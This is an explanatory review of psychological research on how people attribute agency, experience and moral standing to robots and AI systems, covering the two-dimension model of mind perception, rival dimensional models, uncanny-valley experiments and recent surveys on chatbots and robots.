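# Mind perception: how people attribute agency and experience to robots and AI

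## How did psychologists conclude that people see minds in terms of agency and experience?

Mind perception is the attribution of mental capacities, such as planning, remembering or feeling pain, to a person, an animal or a thing, whether or not it has them. Researchers, mostly social psychologists, ask people what they think a dog, a fetus, a company or a robot can do and feel, then study how those beliefs relate to the way people treat it. Waytz, Gray and colleagues (2010), in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, distinguish this from the older study of "theory of mind", which is about how people work out what state another mind is in. Mind perception research also covers whether people think a mind is there at all, and what they do once they think so.

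The scores measure people's beliefs, so a high pain rating for a chatbot does not establish whether it feels anything. These beliefs are still worth studying because people act on them. Banks and Li (2026) argue in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* that perceiving a mind in an AI companion underlies both the promise and the problems of such relationships, whether or not the companion has a mind.

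The best-known result in the field is that people judge minds by two capacities, agency and experience. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel things such as pain, fear, hunger or pleasure. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reported this result in *Science*. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that people judged minds on a single scale, from less mind to more.

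### The 2007 survey

Gray and colleagues put their questionnaire on a public website, with photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a 7-week-old fetus, a 5-month-old baby, a 5-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that communicates through gaze, facial expression, posture and babble.

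Visitors chose one survey from a list of 24. Eighteen were about a mental capacity, and six were about a personal judgment, such as which character the respondent liked more. Each survey repeated a single question for all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters. In the pain survey, respondents said whether the girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle, then did the same for the frog and God and every other pair. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people, or about a hundred for each question.

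Gray and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each character on each capacity, which gave a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. A character's pain score, for example, was the average rating from everyone who took the pain survey. Next they correlated the capacities with one another across the characters. Pain and fear correlate strongly if the characters that score high on pain also score high on fear. Finally, they ran a principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis that replaces many correlated measures with a few weighted combinations of them. The first combination captures as much of the variation among characters as any single combination can, and the next captures as much as possible of what remains.

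The size of a component is its eigenvalue. Each of the 18 capacities contributes one unit of variance after standardization, so there are 18 units to share out. The first component had an eigenvalue of 15.85, and 15.85 / 18 is 88%. The next had 1.46, and 1.46 / 18 is 8%. No other component passed 1.0, a common cutoff, since anything smaller carries less information than a single capacity does. Gray and colleagues kept the two and rotated them, a step that leaves the total variance explained alone but turns the axes so that each capacity lines up with one of them as far as possible. After rotation, 11 capacities went mainly with one component, which they named experience, and seven with the other, which they named agency. A loading is the correlation between a capacity and a component:

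| Capacity | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Joy | .67 | .60 |
| Communication | .66 | .74 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

Experience and agency explain nearly equal shares of the variance after rotation. The paper attributes 88% to experience and 8% to agency, but those percentages describe the components before rotation. Summing the squares of the published loadings gives about 8.7 of the 18 units of variance for experience and 8.6 for agency. The first component before rotation is better understood as the overall amount of mind people see in a character, with a healthy adult rated above a dead woman on nearly every capacity.

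The study also gave each character a position on the two dimensions. According to Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a news summary of the study, respondents placed themselves and other healthy adults highest on both and gave the dead woman neither. They saw the baby as high in experience and low in agency, and God as the reverse. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that Kismet's agency fell between that of the chimpanzee and the five-year-old girl, and that its experience was about the same as the dead woman's. These positions are relative, because respondents compared characters in pairs and judged which could feel more pain, for example, but not how much. Kismet's position on experience therefore means only that people ranked it near the bottom of this list.

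### Blame and protection from harm

Four of the six personal judgments (liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, and thinking it has a soul) correlated with both dimensions, at between .38 and .72. The other two each correlated strongly with only one dimension. Judgments of which character would more deserve punishment if both had caused a person's death correlated .82 with agency and .22 with experience. Judgments of which character the respondent would find it more painful to harm correlated .85 with experience and .26 with agency.

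Gray and colleagues connected this to a distinction they credit to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong and be held responsible, and moral patients, who can be treated rightly or wrongly. A healthy adult is both, while a baby is a moral patient but isn't held responsible for its actions. They interpreted perceived agency as linked to responsibility and perceived experience as linked to rights. Psychologists have since offered several explanations for this.

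Agency is distinct from moral agency, and a person might well credit a chess program with planning but not blame it for anything. Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans about a range of machines, animals and objects, with two questions each on agency, experience, moral agency and moral patiency. A model with four separate factors fitted the answers well, while models with one or two factors fitted them poorly.

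The 2007 correlations are high, but each uses only 13 points, one per character. Having two thousand respondents makes those 13 averages more precise but doesn't add points. With so few points, the 95% interval around .82 runs from about .49 to .94, and the interval around .22 from about −.38 to .69. Gray and colleagues tested the difference within each pair of correlations, and both differences were significant (z = 2.86 for punishment, 2.10 for harm). The pattern is therefore probably real for these characters, though a different set could change it. The punishment result is also partly circular, because one of the seven agency capacities is "morality", which the survey defined as telling right from wrong and trying to do the right thing. People will naturally find a character more punishable if they think it knows right from wrong.

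The capacities also don't divide neatly between agency and experience. Consciousness and pride each fall under experience by only two hundredths of a point. Personality, embarrassment, joy, thought and communication are nearly as evenly split.

The respondents selected themselves. They came through links on other psychologists' websites and lists of online studies, chose which survey to take, and could take it more than once. They were 64% female, 78% white and 70% Christian. Answers varied somewhat with who was responding. More religious people attributed more agency to God, and Republicans attributed less to the robot than Democrats did. But only 23 of 234 such comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 12.

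### Two dimensions, or three, or one

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, repeated the survey with 248 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They again found two dimensions. Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from experience to agency, but the results were otherwise similar.

Critics objected to the usual interpretation of the 2007 study because no participant considered pain and joy together. Some people compared the characters on pain, others compared them on joy, and the two rankings were similar. The rankings show which beings people think of as similar, but not that people regard pain and joy as the same sort of capacity. Similar rankings of countries by wealth and by life expectancy would not show that people confuse money with health.

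Weisman and colleagues therefore reversed the task, asking each participant to rate just one or two beings on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In the first two studies, 405 and 406 people rated either a beetle or a robot. The researchers chose these because people disagree about them, and the method uses disagreement to find which capacities go together. If people who grant a robot pain also tend to grant it hunger, while their views on its memory vary independently, then pain and hunger belong in the same group and memory in a different one. In a third study, 400 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In a fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from a stapler to an adult human.

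All four studies produced three factors, which Weisman and colleagues called body, heart and mind:

- Body covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, and also, to their surprise, free will.
- Heart covers embarrassment, pride, guilt and love, along with self-restraint and telling right from wrong.
- Mind covers seeing, hearing, remembering, communicating and working toward a goal.

Each part mixes feeling with doing, so this scheme does more than subdivide the 2007 one. Self-restraint and memory were both agency items in 2007 but now belong to different factors, and self-restraint shares a factor with guilt.

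To test whether the longer list of capacities explained the difference in results, Weisman and colleagues ran all 40 capacities through the 2007 procedure, with 549 new participants comparing the original 13 characters. The analysis produced two dimensions, close to agency and experience. They concluded that the task was responsible for the difference, and suggested that people may use agency and experience to compare beings, and body, heart and mind to think about what a mental life consists of. But the cause could be either that the 2007 procedure changes what participants attend to, or that it averages away their disagreements before the analysis, whereas the body–heart–mind studies analyzed individual ratings.

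Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, started from the mixed loadings. Malle observed that the leading experience items form a coherent group but the leading agency items do not, since memory and emotion recognition are not obviously about acting. The 2007 list also had no items for perception. In Malle's first study, 148 students each rated one agent on 28 capacities. The 16 agents included a rabbit, a city council and an advanced robot of the year 2050. In the second study, 415 online participants rated an adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home care robot on 54 capacities.

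Malle used parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. In this method, a computer shuffles the real ratings hundreds of times, so that only accidental correlations remain, and records the size of the resulting components. A component in the real data is kept only if it is at least as large as its counterpart in the shuffled data. This is stricter than the eigenvalue-over-1 rule, which tends to keep too many components when the list is long.

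Both studies found three dimensions. Affect covers hunger, pain, anger and joy. Moral and Mental Regulation covers values, obligations, deliberating and planning. Reality Interaction covers perceiving, learning, remembering and communicating. Affect is close to the earlier experience dimension, while the other two seem to divide agency in two. Those two correlated at .42 in the first study when the analysis allowed dimensions to correlate. Malle matched the three dimensions to body, heart and mind respectively, and attributed much of the discrepancy between the two sets to the choice of items. For instance, almost half of the strong "body" items concern basic emotions such as fear and anger.

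The number of dimensions rose again when Malle changed the question. In a later study, 304 people said which capacities an adult, a child or a robot has, and the three dimensions reappeared. Another 159 said which capacities they would *want* a robot to have, and Malle settled on five dimensions: negative feeling, positive and social feeling, moral cognition, social cognition, and reality interaction. Parallel analysis had again pointed to three, but Malle could not interpret them and added components until the result made sense. This is ordinary practice in exploratory work, but it means that the number five depends a good deal on Malle's judgment.

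At the other extreme, *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (Tzelios, Williams and colleagues, 2022) found only one dimension. Students rated 40 to 43 entities, including a chair, a rock, bacteria, Google, the United Nations and an adult human, on six to nine capacities. Nine statistical methods, each run on 500 resampled versions of the data, nearly always indicated a single component, which explained 80% to 85% of the variance.

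This conflicts with the 2007 data less than it seems to. The first component there was even larger, at 88% of the variance, and the two papers differ over whether the small remainder should count as a second dimension. A component with 8% of the variance has an eigenvalue of 1.46 when there are 18 capacities but about 0.5 when there are six, so the 2007 rule would have discarded it from a shorter survey. Tzelios and colleagues used other rules, and one of their lists did contain three good markers of each dimension (hunger, fear and pleasure against memory, self-control and morality), so their result can't be dismissed as an accident of the items. But when the entities range from rocks to people, they rank in broadly the same order on every capacity, which favors a single scale.

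### What changes the count

| Study | Beings | Capacities | Data in the analysis | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 | 18 | Averages | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, 2007 procedure | 13 | 18 or 40 | Averages | 2 |
| Weisman and colleagues, main studies | 2 or 21 | 40 | Individual ratings | 3 |
| Malle, capacities people think agents have | 4 or 16 | 28 to 54 | Individual ratings | 3 |
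| Tzelios and colleagues | 40 to 43 | 6 to 9 | Averages | 1 |

Among these studies, those that average ratings tend to find fewer dimensions, but averaging can't fully explain the difference, because researchers who analyze individual ratings of the original 18 capacities still tend to find two. McMurtrie (2023), in *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found two with 181 participants and several rules for deciding how many dimensions to keep. Finding a third dimension reliably may require both a long list of capacities and individual ratings.

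Even when studies find two dimensions, the traits in each vary with what people are judging. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, morality was grouped with experience. In *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of an edible robot, consciousness, pride and desire were grouped with agency instead of experience. The first experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* produced three factors, including one for emotion understanding and morality, until the researchers set the analysis to extract two. Agency scores from two robot studies may therefore measure slightly different things.

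There is a reasonable case for keeping two dimensions. Some contrast between bodily feeling and thought and control appears in nearly every solution with more than one dimension, while the additional dimensions vary. *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* found this contrast in all the solutions it examined for infants and children, although it also found two factors, social connection and negative affect, that had no clear precedent in earlier work. Malle (2021), in *What the mind is*, summarizes cross-cultural research in which bodily sensation and cognition were common across cultures, but emotion formed its own dimension only in some places. Waytz and colleagues point to similar pairs that other psychologists reached independently, such as warmth and competence in judgments of people. A single scale of mind, whatever its statistical merits, also cannot express the difference between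 deserving punishment and deserving protection.

Recent work on AI mostly proceeds on that basis. Banks and Li describe both three-part models and then adopt agency and experience, while *Perceived AGI* (2026) treats the number of dimensions as unsettled. The simpler scheme hides contrasts that matter for machines in particular. Participants in the studies by Weisman and colleagues readily agreed that a robot can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences in the broad sense, but denied that it has free will or can tell right from wrong. A robot can therefore receive a moderate agency score because people rate its memory fairly high and its conscience very low.

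## Why do machines that seem to feel make people uneasy?

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they look more human, but only up to a point. When a robot looks almost human, liking drops sharply, and it recovers only when people can't tell the robot from a healthy person. Mori plotted liking against human likeness and named the dip in the curve the uncanny valley. He drew a steeper dip for robots that move.

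Stein and MacDorman (2024) point out in *After confronting one uncanny valley, another awaits* that Mori meant the uncanny valley as a guideline for designers, not a scientific theory. Researchers have tested it as a theory anyway, and Diel and MacDorman (2021) report in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* that more than two-thirds of these studies found the effect. Researchers agree much less about the cause. Some think that almost-human faces look diseased or dead. Others blame mismatched features, such as human skin around enlarged eyes, or the difficulty of deciding whether the thing is a person.

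In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that people are disturbed by robots that appear to feel because they assume machines cannot. Both had worked on the 2007 survey, in which the robot ranked far lower for experience than for agency. They reasoned that expressive, humanlike eyes make a robot appear to feel, which conflicts with this assumption. A robot that appears to plan should disturb people less, since they are used to machines that do things.

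There are two claims here, and one could be true without the other. The first is that people find a machine unnerving if they believe it can feel, whatever it looks like. The second is that this belief explains why people find almost-human robots unnerving, the effect known as Mori's uncanny valley.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gray and Wegner recruited 120 people in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot developed at the University of Hertfordshire. Some saw its face, and the others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical components visible. Participants then rated how "uneasy," "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They used the same scale to rate the robot's capacity to feel pain and fear (experience) and to plan and exercise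 self-control (agency).

The second experiment replaced the robot with a "Delta-Cray supercomputer." Forty-five people read that it was just a very powerful computer, that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, or that it could plan ahead and act independently with self-control. In the third, 44 people saw a picture of a man and read that he was normal, that he could not plan or set goals, or that he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear.

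| What people saw or read about | Unease | Perceived experience | Perceived agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar's face | 1.77 | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| Kaspar's wiring | 1.32 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Computer that can feel | 3.27 | 4.53 | 1.83 |
| Computer that can plan | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.97 |
| Ordinary powerful computer | 1.22 | 1.03 | 1.83 |
| Man who cannot feel | 2.88 | 1.70 | 3.50 |
| Man who cannot plan | 1.98 | 4.10 | 2.30 |
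| Normal man | 1.88 | 3.68 | 4.14 |

Kaspar's face raised both unease and perceived experience but barely changed perceived agency. Viewers who credited the robot with more experience also felt more uneasy (β = .42), while agency ratings did not predict unease (β = −.05). Gray and Wegner's mediation test, which checks whether one variable affects another through a third, suggested that the face caused unease at least partly by making the robot seem able to feel.

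The direction reverses in the third experiment, where the man without feelings was the most unnerving of the three. He should have been the least unnerving if people simply found feelings creepy, so the result fits the idea that people react to a mismatch with what they expect. Gray and Wegner suggest that the same reaction explains why philosophical zombies, imagined beings who are just like ordinary people but have no conscious experience, seem so strange.

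The Kaspar experiment is the weakest of the three and the only one that involved a robot's appearance. People who saw Kaspar's face were barely uneasy on average, scoring 1.77 on a scale that starts at 1. The experimenters knew which video each person was watching and could have influenced the answers. The experiment compared a face with no face, so it can't isolate the effect of a more humanlike face. Two views of one robot also can't show an uncanny valley, because a curve that rises, falls and rises again needs more than two points. As is usual with mediation tests, the causation could also run the other way, with people reading feelings into a robot because it unnerves them.

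The supercomputer experiment has the opposite problem, an effect so large that it raises questions. The three descriptions accounted for 83% of the variation in unease, which is extraordinary for a study with about 15 people in each group. Participants read that the computer could feel and then immediately rated how they felt about it, so many may have guessed the point. The experience description was also more convincing than the agency one. It raised perceived experience by 3.5 points, while the agency description raised perceived agency by 2.1. That imbalance does not explain the result, however. Unease rose by about 0.6 for each point of perceived experience and by less than 0.1 for each point of perceived agency. The effect in the third experiment was more ordinary, at about 24% of the variation. (Gray and Wegner print 49%, but their F statistic gives 24%.)

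None of the three experiments measured whether anyone's expectations had been violated. The nearest evidence comes from a separate survey in which 28 people rated how well terms for agency and experience describe typical computers and typical humans. Humans scored far higher on both, by about the same margin. If people expect computers to lack agency as much as experience, a computer that plans should have been unnerving too. Gray and Wegner respond that people's explicit ratings differ from their deeper emotional expectations, which center on experience. That may be right, but their main evidence for those deeper expectations is the unease that the expectations are supposed to explain.

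### Unease without a humanlike body

The supercomputer had no particular appearance, so the second experiment supports the claim that machines that seem to feel are unnerving, but it provides little evidence about Mori's valley, which concerns appearance. Researchers now often treat the two as separate phenomena. The newer one, unease about machines that seem to feel, got its name from *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017).

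Stein and Ohler had 92 people wear virtual reality headsets and watch two digital characters talk. According to the news site ZME Science, the characters complained about the heat, the woman said she was frustrated with a friend who was late, and the man sympathized. Everyone saw the same recorded scene, but the researchers told some participants that people controlled the characters and others that computers did. They also told some that the conversation was scripted and others that it was spontaneous. The scene was eeriest for those who believed they were watching computers act on their own. The groups' ratings of how human and how attractive the characters looked did not differ, so appearance can't explain the difference in eeriness.

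This is good evidence that beliefs about what is behind a character's behavior can make the character eerie. It is less clear that those beliefs were about experience. The characters expressed the same emotions in every version, but the versions differed in who controlled them and how freely they acted, which sounds more like agency. Participants may have thought that only a spontaneous computer could really be frustrated or sympathetic, but they may also have disliked the idea of a computer that acts by itself.

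*The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine* (Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues, 2020) tested experience and agency separately in four online experiments, in which people read short descriptions of a new generation of robots. Robots that could feel were eerier to them than robots that could plan and control themselves, as Gray and Wegner would predict. But the planning robots were eerier than robots presented only as tools. Experience therefore seems to matter more than agency, but agency also makes people uneasy. It had appeared not to in the much smaller supercomputer study.

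That ranking also fits another explanation, which Stein and MacDorman emphasize: people feel threatened when machines acquire abilities they regard as distinctively human. If so, creativity and advanced reasoning should unsettle people too, as well as emotion, and the unease need not depend on any special expectation about feeling. Existing experiments do not clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

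Gray and Wegner suggested that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving for the same reason as their supercomputer. Stein and Ohler's experiment comes close to testing this, but their participants watched strangers talk, and someone who has chosen to confide in a chatbot may react differently. Context also matters. When Appel and colleagues described the robots as working in nursing, the differences in eeriness shrank, perhaps because feelings seem more appropriate in a nurse.

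### Persuading people that a robot feels nothing

If perceived experience causes unease, convincing people that a robot has no feelings should make them less uneasy. Yam, Bigman and Gray (2021) tested this in *Reducing the uncanny valley by dehumanizing humanoid robots*, with larger samples than any of the 2012 experiments. They first surveyed 299 Americans who watched the robot Kaspar. People who tended to dehumanize other people found Kaspar less uncanny, while people who tended to see minds in nonhuman things found it more uncanny.

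In the next study, 782 Americans watched either the humanlike Kaspar or a mechanical-looking version. Half first read a statement that robots cannot feel love, pain or pleasure and are "merely a collection of cold silicon circuits." On a 7-point scale, the statement lowered unease at the humanlike robot from 2.90 to 2.27. It did not significantly change unease at the mechanical one.

Yam and colleagues then repeated the experiment at the Henn na Hotel in Sasebo, Japan, where robots do most of the work. A research assistant greeted 349 Japanese guests before they checked in with a humanoid or non-humanoid robot, and made a similar statement to some of them. Guests who heard the statement felt less uneasy about the humanoid (3.14, versus 3.93 without it) and were no less satisfied with the service. The statement again had no significant effect on unease about the non-humanoid robot.

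These are the best experiments on the question that use actual robots, and they support Gray and Wegner's view that beliefs about feeling contribute to unease at humanlike machines. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that the statement was heavy-handed, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also acknowledge that it may have worked in another way, by removing any doubt about whether the robot was a person or a machine.

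The two studies also give a rough estimate of how much of this unease perceived experience explains. People who did not read the statement rated the humanlike Kaspar about 1.1 points more unnerving than the mechanical version, and the mediation analysis attributed only 0.14 points of that difference, about an eighth, to perceived experience. In the hotel study, perceived experience accounted for 0.40 of roughly 0.9 points, a little under half. The rest of the difference in each study must come from something else about humanlike robots.

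### Eerie faces

*Robots with Display Screens* (Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues, 2013), which Wegner co-wrote, found no sign that perceived experience contributed to unease. A wheeled healthcare robot took thirty people's blood pressure three times each. Its screen showed a realistic human face, a silver version of that face with blank holes for eyes, or no face. The human face received the highest average ratings for experience and agency, but the silver face was rated eerier, at 54 against 40 on a 100-point scale. People who attributed more experience to a face did not tend to find it eerier. The correlation was about zero for the silver face and −.21 for the human one. People who found the human face eerie tended to see the robot as less sociable, less amiable and less trustworthy.

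The study casts doubt on the idea that the most unnerving face is the one that seems to feel most, but it does not rule out a modest link between perceived experience and unease. The difference in perceived mind between the human and silver faces was not statistically significant, and empty eye sockets may be creepy for other reasons. With only 30 people, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −.36 to .36, which includes the correlations of just over .3 that Yam and colleagues found. The interval for the human face, from about −.53 to .16, does not include them.

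Wang, Cheong and colleagues (2020), in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon and the Temporal Dynamics of Face Animacy Perception*, propose almost the reverse of Gray and Wegner's explanation. They think that people see a mind in a lifelike face at first glance, then stop seeing one as they notice that something is wrong, and that this change feels eerie. They also ask why people are comfortable with pets and cartoon characters if seeing a mind in a nonhuman thing is unnerving. Gray and Wegner can explain pets fairly easily, since people expect a dog to feel, but cartoon characters are harder for them to explain.

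To test their proposal, Wang and colleagues showed 58 students photographs of humans, androids (robots built to look like people) and mechanical-looking robots, and asked them to rate how alive each face looked on a 6-point scale. The average for androids was 3.14 when the face appeared for a tenth of a second, 2.44 at half a second and 2.37 at a full second. Human faces stayed near 5 and mechanical ones near 1. In a second study, with 44 students, they removed either the fine or the coarse detail from each android face after the first tenth of a second. Longer exposure no longer made the faces seem less alive, and their eeriness ratings fell slightly, from 4.39 to 3.99 in one group and from 4.07 to 3.83 in the other.

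The second study has a flaw, visible in its published averages. At the shortest exposure, participants saw the same unaltered faces in both conditions, so the ratings should have matched, but they were 3.46 and 2.69 in one group and 3.52 and 2.80 in the other. This is probably because participants completed the two conditions in succession and had already rated the faces several times by the second. Android faces may therefore seem less alive because people have seen them before, not because they are looking for longer. The first study can't rule this out either, since it always showed the briefest exposures first.

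The timing result challenges Gray and Wegner's explanation of eerie faces. Even if it holds up, "alive" is not the same as "able to feel," and Gray and Wegner made no prediction about how people's impression of a face should change over the first second. The result doesn't bear on the supercomputer, which had no face that people could stop seeing as having a mind.

Other researchers think the eeriness of faces has little to do with minds. Diel and MacDorman compared nine types of explanation by asking 136 people to rate 50 images. In some, they had turned the eyes and mouth of a human or cat, or the doors and windows of a house, upside down. On a 100-point scale, the change made humans 49 points eerier, cats 31 and houses 13.

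Configural processing was the most successful explanation, along with a similar one based on unusual features. People recognize a face by the arrangement of its features as well as the features themselves, and they become very sensitive to the arrangement in things they see often. A small error in a human face is therefore more disturbing than the same error in a house. Configural processing correctly predicted eight of the study's nine significant differences, though Diel and MacDorman caution that such scores depend partly on which hypotheses they chose to test.

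They grouped Gray and Wegner's proposal with theories about empathy and tested the group by checking whether more empathetic people found the images eerier, which they did not (r = −.07). This is a poor test of Gray and Wegner's proposal, because they never claimed that empathetic people would be more easily unnerved. The experiment also included no robots, and nobody rated whether anything in the pictures could feel. The houses are better evidence against the proposal. A house becomes eerier when its windows are upside down, though nobody thinks it can feel more, so perceived experience cannot be necessary for eeriness. Gray and Wegner had already conceded something similar when they noted that monkeys also seem to show the uncanny valley.

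Ratajczyk's doctoral dissertation on the uncanny valley likewise found that an artificial character's eeriness depended mainly on its appearance. Whether the mind people attributed to the character matched its appearance affected how likable the character was and how realistic its behavior seemed.

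## How much mind and moral standing do people attribute to today's AI systems?

The experiments on unease mostly used research robots or imaginary computers. Ladak and colleagues asked people about 14 real AI systems, including ChatGPT, the voice assistant Siri, the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba and a self-driving Tesla. Less familiar ones included Jennie, a robotic companion puppy, and Cicero, a Meta program that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation.

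The 975 participants matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each rated a random half of 26 entities, which also included a rock, a river, an ant, a chimpanzee, a corporation and an adult human. They saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each one, then answered eight questions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"):

- Agency: how far it can make plans and work toward goals, and how far it can exercise self-control.
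- Experience: how far it can experience physical or emotional pain, and how far it can experience pleasure.
- Moral agency: how wrong it would be for it to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.
- Moral patiency: how wrong it would be for someone to harm it, and how far it deserves moral concern.

| Average rating | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Lowest non-AI | Adult human |
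|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 | Rock, 4.01 | 93.72 |
| Experience | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 | Plate, 3.64 | 96.93 |
| Moral agency | Roomba, 23.20 | Tesla, 54.58 | Plate, 9.33 | 94.28 |
| Moral patiency | Roomba, 18.41 | Jennie, 35.92 | Rock, 11.74 | 95.39 |

The survey must have taken place after May 14, 2024, because one of its pictures came from a news article published that day, and the paper appeared in April 2025. Since then, OpenAI has replaced the models behind ChatGPT several times. But participants didn't use any of the systems during the survey, so their answers probably reflect each system's reputation and description as much as what it could do.

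Every AI scored below the ant on agency, but this result is less dismissive than it sounds. Cicero's score was clearly below the ant's but not statistically different from a toddler's, so participants seem to have placed the toddler below the ant too. They presumably didn't think ants were cleverer than toddlers, but half of the agency score is about self-control, which toddlers tend to lack, and the description of the ant mentioned building nests and defending a colony.

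In the experience ratings, participants gave ChatGPT about as much capacity for pain and pleasure as a rock, and they rated even Jennie far below the ant.

Moral agency varied the most. The Tesla's score did not differ significantly from the chimpanzee's. ChatGPT's score was close to a cat's, and Roomba's was close to a crab's. All the AIs scored far below the corporation and the adult human.

The AIs ranked above the rock and below the ant on moral patiency. They also ranked below the river, although participants thought the river could feel almost nothing. People can think it wrong to damage a river because others depend on it or because it is beautiful, so the moral patiency questions measure more than sympathy for things that feel. The four AIs with the highest moral patiency (Jennie, the humanoid robot Sophia, the four-legged robot Spot and the Tesla) all have physical bodies, and Ladak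 and colleagues suggest that bodies matter. However, Roomba also has a body and ranked last of the AIs.

Earlier surveys reviewed by Ladak and colleagues also found little moral concern for machines. In one by Pauketat and Anthis, people showed less moral concern for artificial intelligence and robots than for apple trees and murderers. Lima and colleagues asked about 11 possible rights for AI systems, and most people supported only protection against cruelty, though their support was weak.

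### Does perceived mind predict moral standing?

The 2007 survey linked perceived agency to deserving punishment and perceived experience to reluctance to cause harm. Ladak and colleagues tested similar links among the 14 AIs with regressions, which estimate how much one rating changes with another while the remaining ratings stay the same. The results were:

- Moral agency = 31.54 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience
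- Moral patiency = 17.17 + 0.20 × agency + 0.43 × experience

If two ratings of an AI differ by 10 points on experience but agree on agency, the model predicts a difference of 4.3 points on moral patiency. The models also include a separate baseline for each participant and each AI, to account for people who give high ratings throughout and AIs that everyone rates highly.

As expected from the 2007 pairing, experience predicted moral patiency more than twice as strongly as agency did. But agency predicted moral agency hardly better than experience did. People who thought an AI could feel also tended to hold it more responsible, a link the 2007 pairing does not include.

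This failure depends on the analysis, however. Ladak and colleagues ran another model on all 26 entities, with separate slopes for AIs and everything else. For the non-AI entities, moral agency rose by 0.42 points per point of agency and did not rise with experience, which is the 2007 pattern. For the AIs, adding up the published coefficients gives slopes of 0.36 for agency and 0.10 for experience. Agency is therefore clearly the stronger predictor of AIs' moral agency in that model, and the two are equal only when the AIs are analyzed alone. The result for moral patiency is more consistent. Experience predicts it about twice as strongly as agency for AIs in both models.

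Neither model can show that perceived mind causes people to grant moral standing. Someone who thinks a self-driving car should be held responsible for a crash may conclude that it must have been making decisions. Someone who finds Jennie, the robot puppy, adorable may rate it generously on everything, especially as all eight questions appeared on the same page. Adjusting for a participant's baseline doesn't correct for this fondness, because the baseline captures only generosity toward everything on the list.

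Differences in perceived mind also explain little of why people hold some AIs more responsible than others. Cicero had the highest agency score of the 14 AIs, but on moral agency it scored higher than only Roomba and the chess and Go program AlphaZero. The AIs' average agency scores span about 18 points. At 0.28 points of moral agency per point of agency, that would produce a 5-point range in moral agency, but the actual range is 31 points. Similarly, Jennie scored 17.5 points higher than Roomba on moral patiency, and their 12-point difference in experience accounts for only about 5 of those points.

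Ladak and colleagues suggest that the severity of possible harm explains some of the difference, since a car can kill someone. The next three AIs on moral agency were Sophia and two emotional-support chatbots, Replika and Wysa, which could seriously hurt a vulnerable user by giving bad advice. The survey described Cicero as using deception, but only to win a board game. This explanation fits the ranking well, and the wording of the questions may strengthen the effect, since asking how wrong it would be for a car to harm a person brings a crash to mind. Ladak and colleagues also suggest that people look for something to blame when responsibility is unclear, or that people scrutinize AIs more closely when they dislike AIs making moral decisions. The survey did not test any of these explanations.

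### Different questions, different answers

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, reports that 529 people rated ChatGPT below adults but above infants, animals and robots on a factor called Thinking. In a separate survey, ChatGPT scored below an ant on agency. The two results need not conflict, because planning and self-control are only part of what people mean by thinking, and studies with longer lists of capacities have often separated self-control from remembering and communicating. A person can consistently believe that ChatGPT knows far more than a dog and has less self-control.

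The two surveys had similar results for experience. Stone's participants rated ChatGPT lower on it than everything else except robots. Stone also had participants read news stories that described language models in either humanlike or computational terms, and the type of description had no effect on their ratings.

Surveys about AI consciousness give less consistent results. In Colombatto and Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), two-thirds of the people surveyed thought that AI tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness and could have subjective experiences such as feelings and memories, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works. But in a nationally representative US survey by Anthis and colleagues, cited by Ladak and colleagues, only 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient, defined as able to have positive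 and negative experiences.

Much of that gap probably comes from what each survey counts as a yes. The two-thirds includes anyone who attributes even a trace of consciousness to ChatGPT, but the same person could reasonably say that it is not sentient. The US survey's definition of sentience also requires good or bad experiences, while a conscious system might have only neutral ones. The two-thirds figure therefore shows that many people don't rule consciousness out, which is a much weaker view than believing that ChatGPT is conscious in the way a person is.

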